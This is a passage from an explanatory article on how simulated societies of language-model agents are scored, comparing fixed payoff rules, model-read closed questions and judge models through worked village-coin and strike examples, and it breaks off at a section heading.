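# Language-model judges and fixed payoff rules for scoring agents in simulated societies

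## How a simulation turns an agent's words into a score

A generative social simulation is a simulated society in which language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, generate the behaviour of the agents and often of the world around them. Nearly everything happens in ordinary language. An agent receives a description of its situation and replies with the action it will attempt, and another program describes the result. Social scientists build these simulations to study elections, markets or the management of a fishery. AI researchers also use them to compare agents, for example on how well they cooperate with partners they have never met.

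In game theory, the modeller has to specify the payoffs first. A generative simulation doesn't need them at the outset, which *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents as an advantage. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers who want to rank AI systems need clear measures of success, unlike those who want a good story or a plausible model of society. Whoever compares the systems therefore has to add a way to turn the simulation's text into a number.

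### Concordia and its game master

Both papers describe Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind. Its design comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one participant, the game master, tells the players the results of their characters' actions. In Concordia, the game master is a program, usually built on a language model.

An agent in Concordia has a long-term memory of its observations and a set of components, small modules that each hold a statement about one aspect of the agent or its circumstances, such as its plans or its money. The library joins these statements into a prompt, and the language model answers with an action, for instance "Alex makes breakfast". That sentence describes only an attempt. The game master responds with an event statement, which says what the attempted action led to. In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote this step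 as

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent attempts at step $t$, and $\mathbf{z}_t$ stands for the states of the game master's components, which describe the world (who is where, who owns what). The function $f^e$ formats those states as text, and $p$ is the language model. The sign $\sim$ means that the program draws the event $e_t$ at random from the possible continuations, using the probability the model gives each one. Two runs with the same world and attempt can therefore produce different events.

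Writing the event statement is part of a larger job. At each step the game master has to answer four questions:

1. What state is the world in?
2. Given that state, what event results from the players' activity?
3. What do the players observe of the event?
4. How does the event change the grounded variables?

Grounded variables are quantities such as money or votes that the simulation tracks explicitly. A component written in Python stores the value, updates it after relevant events and puts it into words for the game master's model. Tracking also lets the game master check actions. In an economic simulation, it can prevent an agent from paying more than the agent has and tell the agent that its action was invalid. The 2023 paper describes this grounding as the game master's most important responsibility. Grounding matters for scoring because a formula can use a tracked number directly, without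 a person or model first having to interpret a sentence.

The designer chooses how much the language model decides. *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that version 2.0 of Concordia made game masters entities, the same kind of configurable object as the agents. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), a designer using that version can program a feature in Python or leave it to the game master's model, and most environments do some of each. A game master may be free to invent events or tightly restricted by hard-coded limits, so readers can tell little from the term alone about how dependable the events are. Payoffs can also take extra programming. The United Nations University, which built a form-based interface for Concordia, says that standard examples with two to four agents take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, and those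 with custom game masters and payoff logic take up to 1,600.

### A social dilemma in coins

Suppose that four villagers, including Alice, have ten coins each. Each villager either puts all ten into a common chest or keeps them. The village then doubles the coins in the chest and divides them equally among all four, whether or not they paid in. If Alice pays in, her ten coins become twenty and she gets five of them back, so she is five coins better off keeping her ten, whatever the others do. The same is true for each of her neighbours. But each villager ends up with twenty coins if all four pay in, and only ten if none of them do.

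This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating but all lose if nobody does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard two-player case. A convenient way to quantify the problem is to compare the payoff at the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice, with the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the village, these are ten and twenty coins respectively. *CoopEval* (2026) uses the same comparison to colour its payoff charts.

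Researchers also use the term "social dilemma" more loosely. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) ran three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt as social dilemmas. In the Stag Hunt, the players can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. A player who is sure the others will hunt the stag has no reason to desert them, so the paper treats the game as a dilemma of trust and coordination. It treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as one of greed. An agent that "did not cooperate" may therefore have acted out of greed in one game and caution in another.

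### From one action to a ranking

In Concordia, the game master takes the players in random order. When Alice's turn comes, the game master's components update and send her what she can perceive. Her language model answers, "Alice puts her ten coins into the chest." The game master gathers the state of the world, works through a chain of intermediate questions and writes an event statement, such as "Alice drops ten coins into the chest while Bob looks on." The components process that statement. Alice's money goes from ten to zero and the chest's from zero to ten. Bob receives an observation of what she did, but any villager who, in the game master's judgement, did not witness the event receives none.

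Two more villagers pay, and the fourth, Dan, keeps his coins. The simulation then applies a payoff rule, a formula or table that the designer fixed beforehand. The thirty coins in the chest become sixty, and each villager gets fifteen. Alice and the other two payers score fifteen, and Dan scores twenty-five. Three of the four choices were cooperative, so the cooperation rate is 75%.

A cooperation rate is the share of choices or episodes that count as cooperative, so each one affects the rate more when there are fewer of them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports rates for nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision, so one different answer moves a rate by ten percentage points.

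The last step is to rank the agents. Scores from different scenarios seldom share a scale, since one may count coins and another votes. The 2024 Concordia Contest therefore ranked its agents mainly by Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise wins and losses and used to predict which of two agents will win (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*).

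An early mistake affects every later step. If the event statement had said that Alice dropped "a handful of coins" into the chest, the component that updates her money would have had to choose a number, and her score and rank would both have depended on that number.

### Success, welfare and conduct

The village makes it easy to see that "doing well" has several meanings. The table follows Alice through four possible evenings.

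| Who pays into the chest | Alice's coins | The village's coins | Alice's conduct | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 20 | 80 | cooperative | 100% |
| Everyone but Alice | 25 | 70 | uncooperative | 75% |
| Only Alice | 5 | 50 | cooperative | 25% |
| Nobody | 10 | 40 | uncooperative | 0% |

Alice's own success is highest on the evening when she alone withholds, and lowest when she alone pays. A leaderboard based on coins would therefore reward the withholding that a leaderboard based on cooperation would punish. The group's welfare is a third measure, and it still reaches 70 out of a possible 80 when Alice alone withholds, because the other three villagers pay. In this game welfare rises with every villager who pays, but events can break that link. If the game master writes that a flood carried off the chest after all four had paid, the cooperation rate is 100%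 but the village has nothing.

Some benchmarks record these quantities separately. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) defines an agent's average payoff as

$$\text{AveragePayoff}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_{i,t}$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is the payoff to agent $i$ in round $t$ and $T$ is the number of rounds. It reports how often the agent chose to cooperate as a measure of its own. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a suite of 24 games, goes a step further in its Prisoner's Dilemma and logs how often a player gained by defecting against a cooperator, next to the payoff and the cooperation rate. A researcher with all three figures can tell a prosperous exploiter from a prosperous cooperator, which the payoff alone would not allow.

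Welfare is harder to measure, because adding up coins assumes that a coin is worth the same to everybody. The formal protocol of Smith and colleagues avoids this assumption by scoring an agent on the proportion of the population that plays jointly cooperative strategies. For the contest itself, they used individual returns to measure cooperation, because they had designed the scenarios so that an agent needed to cooperate skilfully to do well. This measure works only to the extent that the scenarios reward cooperation. It would fail in the village, where the lone withholder earns the most.

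### Three ways to produce the score

**A payoff rule can score an agent's recorded choices.** The simulation offers the agent a fixed list of options, and code looks up the payoff for the one it chooses. Concordia supports this because a designer can ask an agent for one of several options, as well as for a free sentence or a number. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), each agent occupies a node in a social network and picks GREEN (cooperate) or BROWN (defect) in every round. Its score is the sum of its payoffs against all its neighbours. The colours make it less likely that a model recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma and answers from what it has read about it. The games in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* have a conversation phase before each decision phase, but the payoff matrix applies only to the decisions. An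 agent that promises to cooperate and then defects gets the payoff for defecting, with no deduction for the lie. A strike game in which each worker either strikes or works can be scored the same way. The language model makes the choice but does not score it, although software still has to find the chosen option in the model's reply.

**A payoff rule applied to a model's reading of the text.** The agents act in free prose. A language model then answers a narrow question about the result, such as how many coins Alice put into the chest, and the formula takes its answer as input. Concordia's simulated smartphone divides the work in the same way, though not for scoring. A model reads that Alice wants to schedule a meeting with Bob, selects the calendar function and fills in its arguments, and ordinary code executes the call. The arithmetic is as fixed as in the first scheme, but its input is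 an interpretation. If the model mistakes an announced payment for a completed one, the formula will return the wrong score without any sign of an error.

A judge model is a language model that reads the transcript and assigns the score, usually using a rubric that sets out the criteria and scale. SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social encounters, broadly takes this approach. The judge has to work out what happened, what counts as cooperative, and how much weight to give it. It can give credit for an apology or a kept promise, which the simulation's own variables may not track. Readers can inspect the rubric, but they can't recompute the score from it as they could from a payoff table.

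A study may use more than one of these methods. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* counts the agents' choices to calculate cooperation rates, and uses a judge model to analyse how the agents justified those choices in their written reasoning.

The first method relies least on a language model. In a plain matrix game, the payoff rule looks up the agent's choice in a table, so nothing is left to interpret once the software has read the choice. In a narrated world, a language model acting as game master decides what happens after the choice. It may write that the chest was locked when Alice arrived, or that she came after nightfall. The payoff rule then correctly scores a chest with twenty coins instead of thirty, and Alice gets the same score as someone who never paid, even though she meant to. Because the program samples the event, another agent with the same intention may succeed. A designer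 can reduce this problem by letting code instead of the model decide what happens to the coins.

How often such rulings change a score can't be worked out from the system's design and has to be measured. But because of that design, anyone who wants to reproduce a set of scores needs both the payoff rule and the game master that produced the events. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) therefore points readers to a public copy of the exact Concordia 2.4.0 code behind its results, including two small patches to the game master.

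## Scores computed from explicit payoff rules

A payoff rule can be as simple as a four-cell table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A common version pays both players 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both players get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

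Such tables grow quickly, since five players with two options each can produce 32 combinations. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling drew these games more compactly. If all the players are in the same position, a player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. Two curves therefore describe the whole game. One shows the payoff for cooperating and the other the payoff for defecting, both plotted against the number of others who cooperate.

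In the village with the common chest, when $k$ others pay in, a villager who also pays in ends up with $5(k+1)$ coins, and one who keeps the money ends up with $10+5k$. Plotted against $k$, these payoffs form parallel rising lines, with the line for keeping always five coins higher.

### Five workers and a strike

The curves can also cross. Suppose that five workers each decide whether to work or to strike for a day. The employer pays 3 to anyone who works and nothing to anyone who strikes. But if at least three strike, the employer gives in and pays all five workers 5 more, including those who worked. If $x_i$ is 1 for a worker who strikes and 0 for one who works, the payoff rule is

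$$u_i = 3(1-x_i) + 5\cdot\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_j x_j \ge 3\Big]$$

where the last term equals 5 if at least three workers strike and 0 otherwise. The rule gives these payoffs to a single worker:

| Other workers on strike | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff for striking | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Payoff for working | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Striking is the cooperative choice because it costs the striker 3 and may help everyone. Working pays more in every column except the one where exactly two others strike. There, the worker's own decision determines whether the employer gives in, and striking pays 5 instead of 3. The game is therefore a social dilemma only in the looser sense. In its Nash equilibria, either nobody strikes or exactly three workers do.

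A worker who strikes loses 3 for certain and gains 5 only if exactly two of the other four strike, so striking is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 60%. If the other four each strike independently with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 37.5%. Workers who can't coordinate therefore have no good reason to strike, but a promise can give them one.

The totals for the group are less orderly than the village's:

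| Workers on strike | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Group total | 15 | 12 | 9 | 31 | 28 | 25 |

The first two strikers lower the group's total, because they lose their pay and the employer doesn't give in. The third brings the total to its maximum of 31, and each further striker lowers it by 3. A researcher who used the cooperation rate as a stand-in for welfare would wrongly rank a strike of two above no strike, and a strike of five above a strike of three.

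### Rewards for events in a simulated world

In the strike game, each worker makes one choice. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a much richer set of games with coded scores, spanning more than 50 small two-dimensional worlds and over 250 test scenarios. Its agents are reinforcement learners, not language models. They adjust their behaviour to collect more reward, and they act by moving and using a few special actions such as cleaning or zapping.

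In Commons Harvest, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Whether the apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain nearby. At each time step, the probability of regrowth is 0.025 if there are three or more apples within a radius of 2, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and zero if there are none, so a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The payoff rule has no explicit penalty for overharvesting, but groups that overharvest run out of apples. Clean Up works in a similar way with seven players. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, but cleaning it earns no reward and takes the agent away from the orchard.

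Other worlds in Melting Pot contain an ordinary payoff table. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet. The share of each token in an agent's inventory works like the probability of playing that strategy. If $v_{\text{row}}$ and $v_{\text{col}}$ are the two agents' shares and $A$ is the payoff table, the first agent receives

$$r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A\, v_{\text{col}}, \qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\5&1\end{bmatrix}$$

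Suppose 80% of one agent's tokens are "cooperate" and 80% of the other's are "defect". The formula uses these shares to compute a weighted average of the four cells of the table, which gives 0.84 to the mostly cooperative agent and 3.84 to the other. Code can therefore score degrees of cooperation, as long as the designer has decided what to count.

To evaluate a group of trained agents, Agapiou and colleagues put some of them in a world with unfamiliar partners and average the tested agents' rewards. This score measures success with those partners, which may or may not require cooperation. In one Clean Up scenario, the four partners clean the river constantly and rarely eat, so the three tested agents do best by eating apples and never cleaning.

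"Prosocial" versions of the agents, which shared rewards during training, did worse on average than the self-interested versions. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than agents that acted at random.

Rewards from different worlds have different scales, so the researchers convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

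Here $R$ is the tested agents' mean reward, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the rewards of the worst and best agents in the comparison. The designers intended a random agent to supply the minimum and an agent trained directly on the test scenario to supply the maximum. This sometimes failed. In a world called Coins, the random agent's reward was a large negative number. For example, if the random agent scored −100, the best agent scored 10, and a group that never cooperated scored 0, the group's converted score would be 0.91. The real scores on Coins were misleading for the same reason. The rewards were correct, but the conversion made the agents look strong, and when the researchers watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

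### Sharing a resource without exhausting it

GovSim gives language-model agents a problem much like Commons Harvest. Five agents, each running its own copy of the same model, harvest a shared resource and can discuss how much to take. GovSim mainly tests whether the group can keep harvesting without using up the resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced the platform and includes three such problems.

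The arithmetic depends on a sustainable threshold, the most that each agent can take without leaving less for the next month. Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each agent takes ten tonnes, 50 remain and the lake returns to 100. If each takes twelve, 40 remain and the lake recovers only to 80. Each agent can then take no more than eight tonnes if the lake is to stay at 80.

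The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, the best model's survival rate was below 54%, and all but the most powerful models failed to reach a sustainable outcome. That figure describes the models of 2024 and doesn't set a limit for later ones. The paper also reports that communication between the agents was key to success.

One explanation for the collapses is that agents fail to foresee the long-term effects of their harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that tells each agent the shared resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the threshold. The payoff rule stays the same, but agents no longer have to work out this consequence themselves, so survival rates with and without the prompt measure different things. A later paper, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice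 Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), studies self-governance in a GovSim commons.

Survival doesn't reveal how the agents divided the catch. A lake may last because one agent takes almost everything and four take almost nothing. A researcher who cares about this needs a measure of equality as well. A standard one subtracts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 1:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2n\sum_i R_i}$$

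where $R_i$ is what agent $i$ has received in total and $n$ is the number of agents. Equal shares give a value of 1. In the strike game, three strikers receive 5 each and two workers receive 8 each, which gives an equality of about 0.88. If all five strike, equality rises to 1 but the group total falls from 31 to 25. Both numbers come from fixed formulas, and somebody still has to decide which outcome is better.

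Melting Pot's main score is a mean, so it doesn't measure how evenly agents divide rewards. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents in one version of Commons Harvest could take turns in the best orchards instead of shutting others out. The score wouldn't reward them for sharing the same number of apples more evenly.

### The same rule for people and models

Explicit rules also let researchers give language models the same task that people have already done. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, did this with a public goods game, using agents built in Concordia on the model GPT-4o. The game resembles the village, except that players can contribute any part of their money. Each of four players receives 10 points and contributes some number $c_i$ to a fund, which the game doubles and divides equally:

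$$u_i = 10 - c_i + \frac{2}{4}\sum_j c_j$$

As in the village, players get back half of whatever they put in.

The agents played six rounds under each of three conditions. In the basic condition they only played the game. In the gossip condition they could also send an anonymous note about a group member to that member's next partners. The last condition added ostracism. Before each round, players could vote to exclude someone, and anyone with two or more votes sat out and earned nothing. The remaining three then played with a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2, so each contributed point still returned half a point to the player who contributed it.

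In the original human experiment, people contributed most with gossip and ostracism, less with gossip alone, and least in the basic game. Contributions rose over the rounds in the ostracism condition and fell in the other two. Cross and colleagues counted these as six effects to reproduce. Agents with a personality description and a prompt to think about other players reproduced three. When the researchers added a question about the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings, the agents reproduced the human ordering of the conditions, the fall in the basic game and the rise with ostracism. With gossip alone, their contributions stayed flat instead of falling. When the researchers instead added a question about the agent's emotions, the agents contributed more with gossip alone than with ostracism, the reverse of the human result.

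The payoff formula was identical for all these agents, so the scoring can't explain the differences between them. The wording of the prompts changed what the agents did. Being able to rule out the scoring is a considerable advantage of fixed rules in an experiment. With a judge model, a researcher would also have to show that the judge hadn't responded to the agents' new way of talking.

### Weights for actions that have no price

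Acts of war have no obvious unit, as coins and apples do, so a designer who wants to add them up has to invent one. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models act for nations and used fixed severity weights to score how far their actions escalated a conflict.

The weights a designer chooses can change how models rank, even when the models' behavior stays the same. Suppose a formal protest counts 1 point and a blockade counts 10. A model that makes twelve protests scores 12, so it ranks as more escalatory than a model that imposes one blockade and scores 10. If a blockade counted 15 points, the ranking would reverse. The calculation is exact in both cases, but arithmetic can't determine how many protests are as bad as one blockade, so the designer has to make that judgment when setting the weights.

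The weights are at least public, so a critic who thinks a blockade should count 15 can change one entry and recompute every score from the recorded actions. A ranking that stays the same across a range of reasonable weights is fairly safe to rely on. If small adjustments change the ranking, the researcher should report that instead of a single ranking.

### What a rule guarantees and what it leaves out

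The strike rule always gives the same five payoffs for the same five choices, though rerunning the whole simulation may give different payoffs because the agents may choose differently. Nobody can score below 0 or above 8, so an average of 7 is high. Anyone with the record of choices can check the results. For example, a reported group total of 28 with three strikers must be a mistake, because three strikers always produce a total of 31.

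Explicit payoff rules give a known range of possible scores mainly in small games. Agapiou and colleagues could specify the reward for an apple, but they couldn't work out from that rule the most a group could collect in a world where apples regrow and other agents interfere. They had to estimate that maximum by training agents to do as well as possible, and in some scenarios those agents did no better than random ones.

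A payoff rule's omissions are easiest to see when agents can talk. Suppose that four of the five workers promise to strike, but one of them, Eva, goes to work instead. The other three strike, the employer gives in, and Eva receives 8, the same as if she had said from the start that she would work. The three who kept their promises receive 5 each. If two of them had also gone to work, the one remaining striker would have received nothing, the lowest score in the game, despite keeping the promise.

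The rule can leave out harm in the same way. If a striker smashes a machine, the payoff doesn't change, because the formula has no term for machines. The employer and the customers have no payoffs, so the "group total" leaves out their losses from a strike. As a partial remedy in their own worlds, Agapiou and colleagues suggest recording the rewards of the agents who aren't under test and checking whether those rewards fall when the tested agents arrive. This can't detect damage that never affects a reward.

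Free text also allows actions that the designer didn't expect. For example, a worker might go to work and give half the day's pay to the strikers. The code has to count this as working, count it as striking or reject it, and none of these describes what the worker did. The designer can add a rule for shared pay once somebody has thought of it, or a deduction of 2 for a broken promise. But a formula can't recognise a promise in the workers' conversation by itself, so the deduction also needs some way to detect promises.

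### Who can specify the payoffs?

Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that game theory isn't a neutral tool, because it requires everything in a situation to be expressed in a payoff matrix. The modeller therefore has to know, or assume, how the effects of everyone's actions combine to create incentives. This is sometimes reasonable, but in many social situations nobody knows, so the matrix will contain guesses. For example, a payoff rule might require three strikers for a strike to succeed, but in a real workplace two might be enough if one of them is the only electrician. A language model acting as game master can take that into account even if the designer didn't foresee it.

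Setting payoffs can require considerable knowledge of the simulated system. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia over 100 years. Upstream farmers take water first, and the water that reaches the lake sustains the fish. When asked to derive the games from a written description of the river system, language models produced crude choices between a "high" and a "low" number of irrigated fields. Farmers playing these games kept planting as their budgets shrank, and the downstream households fell deep into debt.

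A human designer then replaced the farming game with a formula. For an upstream farmer who plans to irrigate $s_u$ fields while the downstream neighbour plans $s_d$, the payoff is

$$\pi_u = f_u y + F_u - (f_u c + \kappa) - \tau (s_u+s_d)s_u$$

Here $f_u$ is the number of fields the farmer can irrigate, $y$ is the yield per field and $F_u$ is the income from fishing. The irrigation cost per field is $c$, and $\kappa$ is the household's fixed consumption. The last term is a tax, set by $\tau$, that charges farmers for the social cost of taking water. The poorest household ended the century with a budget of −246 without the tax and 4,042 with $\tau = 0.25$.

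Only the tax differed between those two runs, so the comparison is a fair test of the effect of one term in a payoff formula. Shi and colleagues also told language-model farmers to behave altruistically, and the poorest household still ended in debt with all three models they tried. Comparing that result with the formula version is a weaker test, because the formula version used an algorithm to calculate the farmers' equilibrium strategies, so the method of choosing changed along with the payoffs.

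The Amu Darya study supports Vezhnevets and colleagues' premise, since the designer had to know about crop yields, water needs and fishing before writing the formula. But their argument concerns the incentives inside a model, and a score needn't describe anybody's incentives. Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that Concordia's agents don't maximise a utility function. A researcher can let such agents act as they like in a world without a payoff matrix, then use a fixed rule to count their coins (a grounded variable). The rule reflects what the researcher wants to measure, regardless of what the agents wanted.

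Defenders of rules can reply that scoring without a payoff table still requires weighing one outcome against another. Suppose a judge model reads transcripts of the strike and gives each worker a mark out of ten. A researcher could show it a transcript for each of the 32 combinations of choices and record the marks as a payoff table. To mark Eva, the judge must somehow have weighed her broken promise against her extra pay. It has applied a payoff function too, but an unwritten one whose weights nobody could inspect or dispute beforehand.

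This reply is right about the weighing, but it doesn't make the two methods equivalent. A table based on 32 transcripts would miss much of what the judge model responds to, such as whether Eva apologised or had a sick child at home. Some standards are also hard to write down. Vezhnevets and colleagues cite the American judge Potter Stewart, who couldn't define obscenity but said he knew it when he saw it, to explain how an agent may follow a rule that nobody can state precisely. The example also fits a judge model. Its unwritten standard may therefore be better than any formula the researcher could have produced, but the researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether it is.

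*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) is an exploratory study that shows how values can enter a simulation through a language model's instructions. It compared several systems of government in two similar worlds, one with coded rewards and one built in Concordia. In Concordia, agents seemed to build more houses under the most collectivist system when the game master was told to prioritise equality, and under the most libertarian system when it was told to prioritise productivity. These instructions partly served the purpose of a payoff term in a formula, but had no numerical weight. Dizaji says the findings need further evaluation. The study also doesn't compare two ways of scoring the same behaviour, because the game master shaped events and the coded version used different agents.

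### Games that the models have read about

Even a perfect payoff rule can produce scores that are hard to interpret. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that simply asking a language model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't valid, because models have been trained on countless papers about the game and this surely affects their answers. A model that cooperates may be repeating what it has learned about the game, in which case its score would be a poor guide to how it would act in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

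According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, many researchers think the experiment can be valid if the designer hides the game behind a different story. The five workers could become five tenants deciding whether to withhold their rent, with the same payoffs, but a capable model may still work out the game's structure from the numbers. Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend varying the wording of the questions and details that shouldn't matter, to see whether the results hold.

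With explicit payoff rules, a researcher can tell the story in ten ways and score every version with the same table. Any systematic difference in the scores must then come from the agents' choices, provided that the software has read those choices correctly. If a judge model scored the versions instead, a difference could come from the agents or from the judge, because the judge would also be reading ten different stories.

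## Payoff rules applied to a model's reading of the text

Software can easily read an agent's choice if the agent picked "strike" from a list. This is harder if the agent wrote, "I told the others I'd be with them, but my rent is due on Friday." A payoff rule needs that sentence converted to a 1 or a 0. In the mixed design, a language model does this by answering a closed question, which allows only a few fixed answers, and code then applies the payoff rule to the answer.

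For the strike game, the process might look like this:

1. Each worker's language model writes, in free prose, what the worker does that morning.
2. The game master writes an event statement for each attempted action.
3. The program gives the relevant text to a language model (the reading model) and asks, "Did Eva strike today? Answer yes or no." It repeats the question for the other four workers.
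4. Code records each yes as 1 and each no as 0.
5. Code applies the payoff rule to the five recorded values.

Anyone who thinks the model was wrong about Eva can change her recorded answer from 0 to 1 and recompute all five scores.

In Concordia, as Vezhnevets and colleagues describe it, a model's reading of the text fits naturally into the step where the game master updates the grounded variables. Dizaji added a component that tracks every agent's inventory, skill, building, votes and tax together, while the agents describe their actions in ordinary language. If an agent "helps Carla put up her walls", a person or program has to decide whether that counts as building, trading a skill, or both.

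The 2024 Concordia Contest included a strike scenario in which agents could write whatever they liked. Smith and colleagues report that a "language model-based reward model" scored the outcomes. That model may have only answered closed questions, or it may have assigned the whole score. Each scenario had a theoretical minimum and maximum score, which suggests that a formula was used somewhere in the process. This can be checked in the contest's public code.

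### Asking the agent to choose from a list

A designer can avoid needing a model to read the text by asking each agent to pick an action. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), four agents play roles with two possible actions each, such as an industrialist who chooses POLLUTE or CLEAN. The payoff table covers all 16 combinations. *CoopEval* asks its agents for a probability distribution over the listed actions, so an agent can express hesitation as a number.

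Code still has to interpret the reply, but it can do so by a fixed rule, without inferring what the agent meant. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) limits each reply to one token, a word or piece of a word. A model can still produce any token in its vocabulary, so the code accepts exactly one token for each of the two actions and treats any other as a "null action", which has its own cells in the payoff table.

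A fixed list of actions narrows what agents can do. A worker who can only strike or work can't leave at noon, and an industrialist who can only pollute or clean up can't fit a filter to one chimney. Agents can also see from the list which decision matters, whereas a worker responding in free prose might never think of striking. A cooperation rate from a list therefore measures how often agents cooperate when given the option, while a rate from free prose also depends on whether they think of it.

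Some studies leave the conversation open and restrict only the final decision. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes a Stag Hunt in which each of four players first broadcasts a single word to the group. Each player then replies in a fixed format, with one field for reasoning and another for the choice between "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare". Code can score the choice field alone. The contest's Reality Show scenario also separates talking from deciding, by alternating discussion phases with phases in which the players commit to an action.

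### Where the reading goes wrong

Some conversations don't establish what the agents will do. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each say on the evening before the strike, "I'll strike if the other two do," and the remaining two workers intend to work. All three can keep their word by striking together, for a group total of 31, or by all going to work, for a total of 15. A reading model that counts conditional promises as strikes will report that all three struck, whatever they do the next morning.

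The closed question should therefore be about what Eva did, not what she promised. A model that sees the whole transcript may still give too much weight to a long speech about solidarity and too little to the half-sentence in which she walks through the factory gate. The designer can guard against this by showing the model only the text from the morning. In some games, saying one thing and doing another is part of the play. The action prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* has players consider whether the others' words are a trick.

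A researcher may also want to score broken promises. The mixed design can detect them by asking the model a second question, "Did Eva promise to strike?", and the code can then deduct from her payoff if she promised but went to work. Each extra question adds another chance of error. If the model reads "I'd love to join you" as a promise, the code will penalize a worker who never made one.

People often refuse or agree indirectly, so the reading model may need to know what the speakers know. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested this with 200 short Concordia simulations, each ending in a remark with a literal and a non-literal meaning. For example, "Can you open the window?" is a request if the speaker doesn't know that the handle is broken, but a literal question if both people know and each knows that the other knows. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the listener's next action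 from four options. Its accuracy was consistently low, even when the agents' memories included what the other person knew.

Choosing the next action differs from classifying one that has already happened, and the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in late 2024. The result therefore doesn't provide an error rate for a current reading model. But the window example shows why a single line of dialogue may not provide enough context. If a colleague asks Eva whether she's coming to the picket line and she answers that her rent is due, the model needs the information that strikers lose their pay to interpret her answer.

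Partial compliance causes a different problem, because a clear text may still not fit the question. Suppose two workers strike all day, two leave at noon to join them, and one works all day. If the designer counts half a day as 0.5, the strikers add up to 3, the employer gives in, and the group total is 31. If striking means doing no paid work, there are only two strikers and the total is 9. Neither result involves a misreading, so the designer has to choose the definition and put it in the question before running the simulation.

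Finally, the event statement may leave out what the agent did. "A crowd gathers at the gate while the machines start up inside" doesn't reveal where Eva is, but a model that must answer yes or no will still pick one.

Lombardi and Lenci found a loss of this kind in the second phase of their experiment. After the agents had chosen their actions, the game master wrote an event statement, and another component used it to work out the effects on each agent. In one case, the record contained a character's belief that the other character had noticed his sister, but the model dropped this belief when it condensed the record into an event statement. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well the effects fitted the original scenario on a scale from 1 to 5, and the highest average rating was 2.11.

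The same model produced and rated the effects. The researchers acknowledge that this risks circular reasoning, although two human annotators checked the ratings. Weak reasoning about cause and effect could also have lowered the scores. The experiment therefore shows that an event statement can lose information that later steps need, but it does not measure how often an event statement loses an agent's action.

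These agents chose from a closed list, but information was still lost afterwards. A list removes the reading problem only if the code takes the choice directly from the agent's reply. If the code uses the event statement instead, a model has to recover from prose a choice that the program already had.

When actions are free text, a designer can show the reading model both the attempted action and the event statement, and allow "not stated" as an answer. The two texts may differ, for instance if Eva sets out for the picket line and the foreman locks her in. The designer then has to decide whether the rule rewards what she tried to do or what happened.

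### One misreading near a threshold

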